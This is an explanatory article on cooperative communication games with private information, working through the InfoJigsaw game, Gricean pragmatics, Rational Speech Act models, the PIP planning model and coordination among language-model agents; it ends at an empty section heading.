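# Cooperative communication between language agents with private information

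## The game: two players, two private states, one goal

In a sequential language game, players take turns sending messages or acting, and each holds information that the other cannot see. In the cooperative version, the players win or lose together. Linguists and psychologists use such games to study how people get a lot of meaning out of few words. AI researchers use them to test and train programs that must cooperate by talking. In *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018) built a very small game called InfoJigsaw, in which a complete round takes three moves.

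### One round of InfoJigsaw

The board shows three objects in a column: a circle, a square and another circle. Each object carries a letter and a digit. One player sees only the letters and the other sees only the digits, but both know they are looking for the object marked B2. They take turns, they may send at most two English words at a time, and either can end the game by clicking on an object.

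| Object | What the letter player sees | What the digit player sees |
|---|---|---|
| Top circle | not a B | 2 |
| Square | B | not a 2 |
| Bottom circle | B | 2 |

The goal is the bottom circle, but neither player can identify it alone. The letter player's candidates are the square and the bottom circle, and the digit player's are the top and bottom circles.

The letter player opens with "square" to try out one of her candidates, knowing that she will get another turn if her partner does not click on it. The digit player concludes that the square probably has a B. He sees no 2 on it, so it cannot be the goal, and he answers "circle". She learns that at least one circle has a 2, which is roughly the literal meaning of his answer. She also learns that the square does not have a 2, because if it did he would have clicked on it instead of talking. That leaves the bottom circle as her only candidate,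 and she clicks on it.

Her conclusion about the square is a pragmatic inference. She goes beyond the message's literal meaning by asking why her partner chose it over the alternatives. Her own opening was partly luck, because the square and the bottom circle looked equally promising to her. If she had said "bottom", he would have seen a 2 there and clicked at once.

Several rules push the players towards this kind of economy. The interface accepts only words in an English dictionary, so players cannot join words together to get around the limit. Players may not click on the first turn, which discourages blind guessing. A click ends the game, right or wrong, and a green or red square then shows both players the result. Khani and colleagues recruited pairs of people to play on boards of six objects that differed in colour as well as shape. All that matters about a letter or digit is whether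 it matches the goal, so on such a board the partner could be in any of $2^6 = 64$ private states.

### The definition

Khani and colleagues label the two players $+1$ and $-1$. Player $+1$ acts at odd-numbered steps and player $-1$ at even-numbered steps. The shared state is everything both players can see. Part of it, $w$, stays fixed, and in InfoJigsaw this part consists of the board layout and the goal, B2. The rest is the record of earlier actions, $a_{1:t-1}$, which grows with every turn. Each player $j$ also has a private state $s_j$, which the partner does not know.

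An action $a_t$ is either a message or a move that ends the game. The player whose turn it is chooses it according to a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action:

$$\pi_j(a_t \mid w,\; s_j,\; a_{1:t-1})$$

Everything to the right of the bar is what the player can use: the fixed part of the shared state, the player's own private state and the history. The partner's private state, $s_{-j}$, is missing from that list. When the game ends, both players receive the same score,

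$$U(w,\; s_{+1},\; s_{-1},\; a_{1:t})$$

and this score does depend on both private states. So each player has to choose actions whose value turns on something only the partner can see. To do that well a player needs a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the partner's possible private states, and has to revise it as messages arrive.

In InfoJigsaw, each player's private state reduces to a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the object matches the goal as far as that player can see. In the example, read from top to bottom, the letter player has (0, 1, 1) and the digit player has (1, 0, 1). The goal is the only position where both players have a one.

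### What a common payoff settles

A common payoff is a scoring rule that gives both players the same reward. In their mathematical model of the game, Khani and colleagues set it at 100 points for the right object, minus 100 for a wrong one, and minus 50 for every action along the way. The people who played never saw these numbers. Their instructions were to find the right object with as few messages as possible. The example round took three actions, so it scores $100 - 150 = -50$. If the digit player had instead guessed between the two circles on his first turn, with even odds, the click would have earned zero on average and the penalty for two actions would have brought the expected score to $-100$, which is 50 points worse than sending one more message.

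Under a rule like this, neither player gains by lying. If the digit player had claimed a 2 on the square, his partner might well have clicked on it, and he would have lost exactly what she lost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, treats identical preferences as a strict condition. Two teammates who win a prize together or not at all meet it, but two agents who each want a prize that only one can have do not. When agents have identical preferences and a working communication channel, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because the leader gains nothing by lying and the followers gain nothing by deviating.

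A player can be sincere and still be misunderstood or unhelpful. A player who says only "circle" might be asking whether any circle fits, or reporting that at least one does, or that all of them do. The report might also be true but useless, if the partner needed to hear about the square. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of tasks that tie language to a visible scene, describes how partners who see different views of the same scene can reach a false agreement, in which each is convinced that they have settled on the same thing when they have not. This can happen even if neither partner has said anything untrue.

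A listener can rely on the assumption that the partner is trying to help. In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a more or less cooperative enterprise and proposed four norms for it, now known as the Gricean maxims: be truthful, say as much as is needed and no more, be relevant, and be clear. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver says she is low on petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. He has not said that the station is open, but his reply would be irrelevant if it were shut, so she can conclude that he thinks it is open. The letter player reasons about the square in much the same way, because "circle" would have been an odd thing for a partner to say if they could see a 2 on the square.

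Players also need to keep track of which knowledge they know they share. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines common ground as whatever a group of people know, perceive or assume, and believe that they share. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows why the belief in sharing matters. Betty writes to Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town, so both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. A single email addressed to both would make it common ground. Messages in InfoJigsaw are always shared like that single email, so the words enter the common ground as soon as a player sends them, though what the sender meant by them may not.

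### Three games that look similar

In a one-shot reference game, both players see the same set of objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes it and the listener picks an object. Fried and colleagues mention a version with three colour swatches, where the meaning of "plain blue" can depend on the other two swatches. Reference games call for pragmatic inference, but the listener has no private state for the speaker to discover and, in the one-shot form, cannot reply. They therefore have no equivalent of the digit player's "circle", which both responds to a message and reports something new.

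In a negotiation, both sides have private information and can often talk freely, but their payoffs differ. Hammond and colleagues give the example of selling a second-hand car. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer canntake the seller's word for it, even when the car is good and the seller would gladly prove it. A sale that would have benefited both may then fall through. Better reasoning or clearer language will not necessarily solve this problem, because it comes from the incentives. In a game with a common payoff, players have no such reason to distrust each other, so when a message fails, the cause must be something else.

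Players can also share a goal but have no chance to talk. Drivers on the same road all want to avoid a crash, and keeping left works as well as keeping right as long as everyone does the same. Hammond and colleagues tested this kind of situation with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The trained models had the same objective but followed incompatible rules and could not tell each other which. Cooperative language games let players share such information, so the question is how well they do it.

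### Where the game comes from

The oldest formal ancestor of this game is the signalling game in David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis, a philosopher, wanted to explain how words could get their meanings by convention when nobody could have met to agree on them, since a meeting would already need a language. Bertrand Russell had mocked such a meeting as "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). Lewis started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). The sender knows the route, the receiver has to act on it, and both want the action to fit the route. A convention in this sense is a use of signals that works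 because both partners follow it, even though a different one, such as the opposite lantern code, would have worked just as well.

Both players in the Cards corpus have private information and can act, whereas in Lewis's game only the sender has private information and only the receiver acts. *Goal-driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus* (Potts, 2012) describes the corpus, a set of 1,266 transcripts of an online game. Two people search a maze for playing cards and try to collect six consecutive cards of one suit. Each can hold only three, so neither can finish alone. They see their own position but not their partner's, and they see cards only within a few squares. They can talk freely but have a limited number of moves. Potts found that answers to "Where are you?" depended on what the players were trying to do at that moment. "Upper left" was enough while they were dividing up the board,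 but finding a particular card required a much more exact location. Only 35% of the games ended in a win, and many losing players apparently believed they had won.

Cards combines conversation with a good deal of movement, whereas MutualFriends, introduced by He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, involves only conversation. Each player gets a private list of 5 to 12 friends, with details such as school and employer. Exactly one friend is on both lists, and both players must select that friend. The researchers collected about 11,000 dialogues between people typing ordinary English. In one, a player says that most of her friends work for Google, and her partner asks "do you have anyone who went to columbia?" This is literally a request for information, but as He and colleagues point out, it also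 suggests that the partner has friends from Columbia, who probably work at Google. A year later, InfoJigsaw also gave each player a private state but limited the language to two words per turn, so that researchers would have little to explain besides the players' strategy.

### Language models as players

Many of the newer players are language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, giving it instructions and observations and carrying out the actions it writes. Such an agent fits the definition of the game quite directly. The model's input contains the rules, one player's private state and the conversation so far, and its probabilities over possible replies are its policy.

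Developers can improve that policy by reinforcement learning. The model plays many games, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. The easiest partner to provide is a copy of the model. Playing with copies, for training or for testing, is called self-play. He and colleagues tested their neural network this way, by having it chat with itself. Because copies share all their habits, a high score in self-play does not show how well the model would do with an unfamiliar partner.

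Cooperative communication matters in practice because developers now divide work among several agents, and the results often disappoint. Hammond and colleagues think that agents are most likely to share a goal when one person or company deploys several of them on the same task, which is a common arrangement. They also expect coordination failures to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. So far, the gains over a single agent on standard benchmarks often remain minimal, which led Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, to examine seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. *ToMAS* (2026) draws on a taxonomy of failures from 1,642 annotated runs, in which most failures trace back to poor specification or coordination rather than to weakness in the underlying model. It adds that agents often fail to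 combine information spread among them even when they exchange messages successfully. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed debates between agents and found that agents failed to correct an earlier mistake in 94.9% of them. Groups also often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held. The evidence from debates is indirect, because debaters work on the same question and need not have private states, and the models tested were open-weight, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. It is also hard to tell what any agent knew at a given moment in runs like these. In a game such as InfoJigsaw, the experimenter sets both private states and can therefore check whether a message held enough information and whether the partner should have worked it out.

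## Inferring the partner's private state from a message

How much a player should infer from a message depends on how they read it. A literal reader discards every private state in which the message would be false and treats the rest as equally likely. A pragmatic reader also considers why the partner chose that message, which can reveal much more, but only if the reader has a fair idea of how the partner thinks.

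### What "circle" literally means

Khani and colleagues chose a weak literal meaning for "circle": at least one object compatible with the speaker's private state is a circle. Their model has to infer any stronger meaning by reasoning about the speaker.

In symbols, let $s$ be a private state, written as a grid of ones and zeros, and let $v_x$ be a grid with a one wherever an object has the property $x$. The literal meaning of the word $x$ is the set of private states that overlap with that grid:

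$$M(x) = \{\, s : s \wedge v_x \neq 0 \,\}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ keeps a one only where both grids have a one. Two-word messages work much the same way. "Blue top" means some matching object is both blue and at the top. No object is both a square and a circle, so "square circle" means at least one square or circle matches. The meaning of "yes" and "no" depends on the previous message. If one player says "circle" and the other replies "no", then none of the circles match, as far as the second player can see.

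On the three-object board, the digit player could be in any of $2^3 = 8$ private states, and "circle" is true in six of them. It excludes only the state where nothing matches and the one where the square alone does. Let $R$ be the set of states that remain, in which everything the partner has said is true, and let $|R|$ be their number. A depth-0 listener, who reasons purely literally, divides belief evenly over them, so the belief $b_0$ in a possible partner state $s'$ is

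$$b_0(s') = \begin{cases} 1/|R| & \text{if } s' \in R \\ 0 & \text{if } s' \notin R \end{cases}$$

The listener's own state narrows the possibilities further. The letter player sees a B on the square and on the bottom circle. She knows that the board contains a B2, so at least one of those two objects must have a 2. This rules out the state where only the top circle has a 2 and leaves five states. The bottom circle has a 2 in four of them and the square in three. Khani and colleagues used only boards with exactly one goal object, so she could also rule out the two states in which the square and the bottom circle both have a 2. The bottom circle would then be the goal in two of the three remaining states. Literal reasoning can't rule out any more, so if she clicked the bottom circle now, she would have a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

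### Why this word and not another

Grice's account of conversation explains how a listener can infer more from the same word. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) gives the example of a speaker who says that Alex ate some of the cookies. A cooperative speaker who knew that Alex had eaten them all would have said "all", which is more informative, so the listener can infer that Alex did not eat them all. This inference requires the speaker to know how many Alex ate. InfoJigsaw meets that requirement because each player can see all of their own private state.

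In the traditional version, such an inference either goes through or fails. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, made it a matter of degree, and their model became the basis of the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) family. It consists of a literal listener $L_0$, a speaker $S_1$ who thinks about that listener, and a pragmatic listener $L_1$ who thinks about that speaker. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the three rules in a form equivalent to this one, where $s$ is the state that the speaker wants to convey and $u$ is the message:

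$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot \mathbf{1}[s \in M(u)]$$

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot S_1(u \mid s)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the values still need scaling to add up to one. The literal listener starts from a prior belief $P(s)$ and drops every state in which the message is false. The speaker favours messages that would lead this listener to the right state, with a penalty $C(u)$ for messages that take more effort. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how consistently the speaker picks the best message. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule, weighting each state by how likely a speaker in that state would be to send the message.

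Suppose the players can see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All words take the same effort to say, all objects are equally likely beforehand, and $\alpha = 1$. The speaker says "blue".

| | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
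| Probability that the speaker says "blue" for this object | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "blue" | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

A speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square", and either word gives a literal listener an even chance of finding it. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "circle", which identifies the object with certainty, so this speaker is twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue". A listener who hears "blue" therefore has evidence that the speaker means the square.

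The shift is small because a speaker with $\alpha = 1$ often picks the less informative word. With $\alpha = 4$, the listener's belief in the blue square would rise to 17/19, or about 89%. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the speaker picks any true word at random and the listener's belief returns to 1/2. The inference is also stronger when one word is much more informative than the other. In Degen's cookie example there are four cookies, and if Alex ate them all, "all" is four times as likely as "some" to lead a literal listener to the truth. On hearing "some", a literal listener assigns a probability of 1/4 to Alex having eaten all four, while a pragmatic listener who assumes $\alpha = 1$ assigns only 1/16.

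Scontras and colleagues point out that prior beliefs can outweigh the inference. If the listener already thought the blue circle was three times as likely to be the target as the blue square, hearing "blue" would lower the circle's probability only from 3/4 to 2/3, so the circle would remain the best guess.

Scontras and colleagues also show that the speaker's rule contains three of Grice's four maxims. The speaker never sends a false message if a true one is available, prefers messages that are true in fewer states, and avoids ones that take more effort to produce. These behaviors correspond to being truthful, saying as much as is needed and being clear. The basic model has no separate term for the fourth maxim, relevance. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes an extension that adds relevance by scoring a message only on what the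 listener learns from it about the current topic.

### Evidence from what the partner did not do

In a reference game, the speaker's only alternatives are other words. A player in InfoJigsaw can usually click instead, so the decision to talk at all is informative. Khani and colleagues handle words and clicks with a single update:

$$b_k^{\text{new}}(s') \propto b_k^{\text{old}}(s') \times P_{k-1}(a \mid s', h)$$

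Here $a$ is the partner's latest action and $h$ is the history before it. The old belief has not changed since the partner's previous turn, because the only action in between was the listener's own, which gave no information about the partner's private state. The other factor is the probability that a partner in state $s'$, reasoning at depth $k-1$, would have taken action $a$ after history $h$. That probability comes from the partner's planning, which the next section covers.

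Consider the letter player again, just after her partner has said "circle". To isolate the effect of his not clicking, take two of the three states that literal reasoning left her with. The top circle has a 2 in both, and the other 2 is either on the square or on the bottom circle. Suppose she thought these equally likely before he spoke. "Circle" is true in both, so a literal listener still gives the square a probability of 1/2. Now suppose that a partner who sees a 2 on the square would say "circle" with a probability of only 0.1, because he would normally click, while a partner who sees no 2 there would say it with a probability of 0.8. A pragmatic listener calculates

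$$P(\text{2 on the square} \mid \text{“circle”}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{9}$$

She can now click on the bottom circle with an 8/9 chance of being right. Only the ratio between 0.1 and 0.8 matters here. "Top" is also true in both states, and she would have learned just as much about the square from it if he were eight times as likely to say it when the square had no 2 as when it had one.

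The same update gives "circle" a stronger meaning. Khani and colleagues note that a player who says "circle" when "top circle" or "bottom circle" was available implies that more than one circle matches, although the literal meaning requires only one. Their model predicted people's moves less well without this reasoning. In a longer conversation, the listener has to repeat the update after every message. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends RSA to do this.

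### How far people reason like this

Frank and Goodman tested their model on 745 people recruited online, each of whom gave a single answer. Some bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and others bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. A third group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word they did not know. This group's bets measured how much each object stood out by itself, and the model used them as its prior. The correlation between predictions and bets was 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners.

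Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that those figures overstate the case for pragmatic inference. In about a third of the original items, the word fitted only one object, so nobody needed to reason about the speaker. In about 40%, no reasoning could determine which object was meant. Only about 17% resembled "blue" in the example above, where thinking about the speaker favours one object. They ran three further experiments and compared RSA with a literal listener model that also accounts for how much each object stands out. The literal listener model fitted people's answers just as well. People in the speaker's role chose informative words, but those in the listener's role rarely made use of this.

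Some linguists raise a different objection, that grammar produces many of these inferences. In *Reference games and the nature of exhaustification* (2021), Asherov, Fox and Katzir argue that a listener can understand "the crate with a banana" as if it contained a silent "only". They use crates of fruit to restate two results from an experiment by Vogel and colleagues (2014). In the first case, one crate is empty, one has a banana, and one has a banana and an apple. Given the word "banana", 75% of participants chose the equivalent of the crate with just a banana. In the second case, the first two crates also contain a pear, so no crate has only a banana, and 52% chose the equivalent of the second crate. A speaker who meant the crate with the apple could have said "apple" in either case, so Asherov and colleagues argue that models like RSA wrongly predict the same inference in both. The graded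 version does predict a drop, though a smaller one than Vogel and colleagues observed. With $\alpha = 1$, the equations above give 3/4 for the first case and 3/5 for the second.

Deeper reasoning appears to be rarer still. In most of the experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants did no better than chance when understanding a signal required such reasoning, though about 15% of participants in a more complex task showed some evidence of it.

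Large language models can interpret many such messages without the equations. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game in which a clue conveys a number on a scale, such as "early winter" for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100). The strongest models in the study, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (since overtaken by newer models), guessed about as accurately as people. Adding an RSA calculation did not significantly improve their guesses, but it did improve the clues that models gave. Explicit reasoning about the partner may therefore help a model more in choosing a message than in interpreting one.

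### When the listener has the wrong partner in mind

The letter player's 1/9 is only as accurate as the two probabilities used to compute it. Suppose the digit player reasons less deeply than she thinks. He never considers clicking and just names a matching shape, choosing at random if there are two. He would then say "circle" half the time if the square has a 2, and always if it doesn't. The correct probability that the square has a 2 is then 1/3, so if she believes it is 1/9, she will be wrong three times as often as she expects.

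A message is also weaker evidence if the partner sometimes acts at random. Suppose that half the time he follows the strategy she expects, and otherwise he ignores the board and says "circle" with probability 0.5. The square's probability is then 6/19, or just under a third. Khani and colleagues allow for some randomness by adding 0.01 to the probability of every action and rescaling, so a single odd move cannot rule out a state.

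People seem to make a similar allowance for their partners. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, asked 79 people to interpret messages that supposedly came from either an adult or a four-year-old. For example, the message was "red" and the display included a red square and a red triangle. The speaker had a symbol for "triangle" but none for "square", so a speaker who meant the triangle could have been clearer, and pragmatic reasoning therefore favours the square. On such trials, participants divided 100 points among the objects and gave the favoured one an average of 70.8 if they thought the speaker was an adult and 57.3 if they thought it was a child. A second experiment with 160 people found a smaller difference.

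Mayn and colleagues represent the listener's doubt with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$S(u \mid o) \propto \lambda\, S_1(u \mid o) + (1 - \lambda)\, S_0(u \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is the object, $S_1$ always picks the best message, and $S_0$ picks a true message at random. Even if $\lambda = 0$, the model gives the red square a probability of 2/3, because a random speaker who meant the triangle would say "red" only half the time. The average for the child was below 2/3. Some participants probably did not reason about the speaker, and many of them explained their answer as a guess between the two red objects.

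Language-model agents can also fail to coordinate when their reasoning depths don't fit together. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, built agents with a fixed reasoning depth of 0, 1 or 2. An agent above depth 0 predicts its partner's move by assuming that the partner reasons one level less deeply. In one of their games, two agents score only when they choose different options. Pairs whose depths differed by one scored the maximum of 75 points. Two depth-1 agents scored nothing, because each made the same prediction about the other and adjusted in the same way. Mu and colleagues also built an agent that makes a prediction for each of the three depths and relies on the depth that has been most accurate so far. None of these agents could send messages, and a single message might have been enough to settle which option each would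 choose.

A listener's expectations can be wrong even when its partner is a copy of itself. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), many language models were better at judging whether a message suited its context than at producing a suitable one. A model that expects its partner to speak as well as it listens could therefore read too much into a copy's words. Partners can also make mistakes. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that the simulated listeners in studies of planned communication never consider whether the speaker has overlooked something. If the digit player had missed a 2 on the square, he would still have said "circle", and his partner would have drawn the wrong conclusion despite reasoning correctly.

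All of these calculations assume that both players give words the same literal meanings, an assumption Frank and Goodman state explicitly. If the digit player meant "circle?" as a question, he would not be reporting anything about his own digits. Goodman and Frank describe models in which the listener is unsure of the meanings and infers them together with the speaker's intention. *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* (Smith, Goodman and Frank, 2013) presents a related model in which pragmatic inference and word learning are parts of the same process.

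The listener also has to know which other messages the partner could have sent. If the speaker in the colour example could not say "circle", "blue" would be the only true word for the blue circle. The pragmatic listener should then favour the circle by 2/3 to 1/3, reversing the earlier result. Researchers can list the alternatives in a small game, and Khani and colleagues simplified theirs by keeping only the 1,259 of 1,680 games in which every message contained one of 12 common words, "yes" or "no". Fried and colleagues consider the need for a fixed list a key limitation of RSA, since ordinary conversation has no such list. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, used language models to generate the alternatives. The suggestions were generally suitable, but when the models also had to evaluate them, the models were better at intuitive judgements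 than at the formal measures that pragmatic theories use.

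## Choosing what to say and when to act

The letter player's 1/9 depended on two assumed numbers, which were how likely her partner was to say "circle" if the square had a 2 and how likely if it didn't. Deriving such numbers requires a model of how a player decides between talking and clicking. Khani and colleagues call their model PIP, short for planning, inference and pragmatics. Inference and pragmatics make up the belief update. Planning uses the updated belief to choose an action by working out what each option would probably lead to.

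### How PIP values an action

Gmytrasiewicz (2020) argues in *How to Do Things with Words* that a message is valuable only for the beliefs it produces. An agent can therefore plan messages like any other action.

PIP does this by looking forward from each option to the end of the game. Suppose it is player $j$'s turn after the history $h$, and both players reason at depth $k$. Let $V_j^k(s, s', h)$ be the score they can expect if player $j$'s private state is $s$ and the partner's is $s'$. If the game is over, this is simply the actual score $U$. Otherwise the model averages over what player $j$ might do next:

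$$V_j^k(s, s', h) = \sum_{a} \pi_j^k(a \mid s, h)\; V_{-j}^k(s', s, h{+}a)$$

Here $h{+}a$ is the history with action $a$ added. The subscript changes from $j$ to $-j$, and the two states swap places, because the turn passes to the partner. The formula needs both private states, and a real player knows only one. So the player goes through the partner's possible states, works out the expected score in each, and weights it by the belief $b_k$. PIP measures the result against $U_{\text{stop}}$, the score for ending the game on the spot without finding the goal:

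$$E(a) = \sum_{s'} b_k(s')\,\big[V_{-j}^k(s', s, h{+}a) - U_{\text{stop}}\big]$$

$$\pi_j^k(a \mid s, h) \propto \max\big(0,\; E(a)\big)^{\alpha}$$

PIP gives zero probability to any action that is no better than giving up, before it adds a small chance of a random move. Among the other actions, those with a higher expected gain are more likely, and a larger $\alpha$ favours the best one more strongly. Khani and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10.

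When his partner says "square", the digit player can guess between the two circles, for an expected gain of 50 points, or reply "circle". If his partner then has an 8/9 chance of clicking correctly, replying has an expected gain of about 78 points. That is 1.56 times the gain from guessing, and raising this ratio to the tenth power makes him about 83 times as likely to say "circle" as to click on a particular circle.

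### What one more message is worth

Those gains follow from the payoffs of 100 for a right click, minus 100 for a wrong one and minus 50 per action. Let $p$ be the chance of being right if a player clicks now, and $q$ the chance that the partner will be right after one more message. The gain from clicking is $200p - 50$, and the gain from sending the message is $200q - 100$. The message is the better choice only if

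$$q - p > 0.25$$

The extra action lowers the score by 50 points, and turning a wrong click into a right one raises it by 200. A player who is more than 75% sure should therefore click, because even a message that made her certain would gain her less than 50 points. With literal reasoning alone, the letter player had a two-in-three chance of being right after "circle", so another message would be worthwhile only if it raised that chance above 11/12. In this case, pragmatic inference raises her chance to 8/9, so she should click, which saves a message.

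Designers of robot and software teams have used a similar rule. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, analyse a system called STEAM, in which an agent that knows the team has reached its goal must decide whether to tell the others. It tells them if the probability that the team would otherwise fail to coordinate, multiplied by the penalty for that failure, exceeds the penalty for sending the message. With penalties of 200 and 50, the probability threshold is again 0.25. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tended to communicate more than it should in a wide range of settings. Its rule uses fixed estimates, whereas the best decision depends on what would happen with and without the message.

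*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe et al., 2025) introduces Collaborative Battleship, a game in which language models choose between asking and acting. The Captain searches for hidden ships on an 8×8 grid and on each turn either fires at a tile or asks the Spotter, who sees the whole board, a yes-or-no question. The Captain may ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. Unlike a player in InfoJigsaw, the Captain has nothing to tell the other player, so the game isolates the decision whether to ask again or act.

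Grand and colleagues wrote a simple rule for deciding whether to ask a question or shoot. The program picks the most informative of the questions the model proposes and works out how likely the best shot would be to hit after each possible answer. It averages these two chances, weighted by how likely each answer is, and multiplies the average by 0.95 to favour acting sooner. It asks only if the result is higher than the chance of a hit right now. Suppose the best shot has a 40% chance of hitting. If "yes" would raise it to 70%, "no" would lower it to 30%, and the two answers are equally likely, the average is 50%. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 47.5%, which is higher than 40%, so the Captain should ask.

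Without such help, two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, asked 14 to 15 questions per game, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all early. People and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later. Choosing more informative questions raised the weaker models' targeting score by less than 0.03. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both hitting ships and finding all of them. When Grand and colleagues also had a program calculate the best shots and apply the rule for asking, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, above GPT-5's unaided score of 0.716. The weaker models had apparently been getting useful answers but failing to act on them.

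### Why looking ahead favours short messages

PIP looks ahead a limited number of turns and assumes that the last action it considers is a click. With a horizon of one turn, the partner has to click straight after the message, so the message must contain everything the partner needs. With the usual horizon of two, the partner can reply and leave the click to the first player, so the first message can leave something out.

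In the opening turn of the example, the letter player's candidates are the square and the bottom circle, and her partner also sees a 2 on the top circle. She can say "square" or, if a fuller message were available, tell him both of her candidates at once.

| Message and horizon | Score if the square is the goal | Score if the bottom circle is the goal | Average gain over giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
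| "Square", one turn ahead | 0: he clicks on it | −100 on average: he guesses between the circles | 50 |
| "Square", two turns ahead | 0: he clicks on it | −50: he says "circle" and she clicks | 75 |
| Fuller message, either horizon | 0: he clicks on it | 0: he clicks on it | 100 |

These figures assume that both players take the best available action from then on. With $\alpha = 10$, a player who looks one turn ahead would be 1,024 times as likely to choose the fuller message as to choose "square". A player who looks two turns ahead would be only about 18 times as likely. Looking further ahead makes a partial message much less risky, though the short message still isn't the best of the three.

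In the real game, players may be unable to send the fuller message. They can send only two words, and "square bottom" literally means only that at least one of the two objects matches, so people gave information a little at a time. When Khani and colleagues shortened PIP's horizon to one turn, it selected each message to disclose as much as possible and gave low probabilities to the gradual exchanges that people had.

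### How well PIP predicts people

For the human data, Khani and colleagues recruited 200 pairs of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirty-two pairs left early. The remaining 168 each played the same ten boards in random order, for a total of 1,680 games. On average, a pair found the goal in 7.5 of its ten games. Success rates ranged from 64% on the hardest board to 82% on the easiest. The researchers saw no sign that players improved with practice.

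The boards were designed to require some strategy. Each player had at least two candidates that never all shared a colour, shape or position, so one word could not describe all of them exactly. People's opening messages also varied a good deal. On one board, some started with a broad message such as "square diamond" and others with a specific one such as "blue square", and the 20 most common openings accounted for only 72% of the total.

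Khani and colleagues compared PIP with two simple policies on the 1,259 games left after removing those with rarer vocabulary. The random policy picks any message that is literally true, or clicks on any of the player's own candidates, with equal probability. The greedy policy is more likely to choose messages that rule out more private states. On the three-object board, "circle" excludes two of the eight possible states and "top circle" excludes four, so the greedy policy is twice as likely to choose "top circle". It is also more likely to click when the goal's location is more certain, but it doesn't take into account what the partner will do next.

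Khani and colleagues scored each model by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what a person actually did, averaged over actions. PIP scored higher than both simple policies. They then weakened one part of PIP at a time. They also ranked the possible actions from most to least probable under each version and recorded where people's actual messages fell, so a lower rank number means a better prediction.

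| Version of PIP | Change in log-likelihood per action | Average rank, all rounds | Average rank, round 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| Literal listener, without pragmatics | −0.21 | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| Looks one turn ahead instead of two | −0.05 | 17.2 | 11.6 |
| Remembers only the latest message | Better overall, but −0.15 after step 3 | 16.9 | 13.1 |

If these are natural logarithms, removing pragmatics lowered the typical probability of a person's move by about 19%, and shortening the horizon lowered it by about 5%. The effect of planning may have been small partly because the games averaged just under three actions, including the click, so there was seldom much to plan for. In the later rounds, shortening the horizon did more damage than removing pragmatics, at least by rank.

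Oddly, a version of the model that used only the latest message predicted people's moves better overall than the version that used the full history, and did worse only in longer games. Khani and colleagues suspect that inference from the full history adds noise, which hurts predictions when the earlier messages aren't needed. Their evidence for the inference part of the model therefore comes from a minority of the moves.

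### Predicting people and playing well

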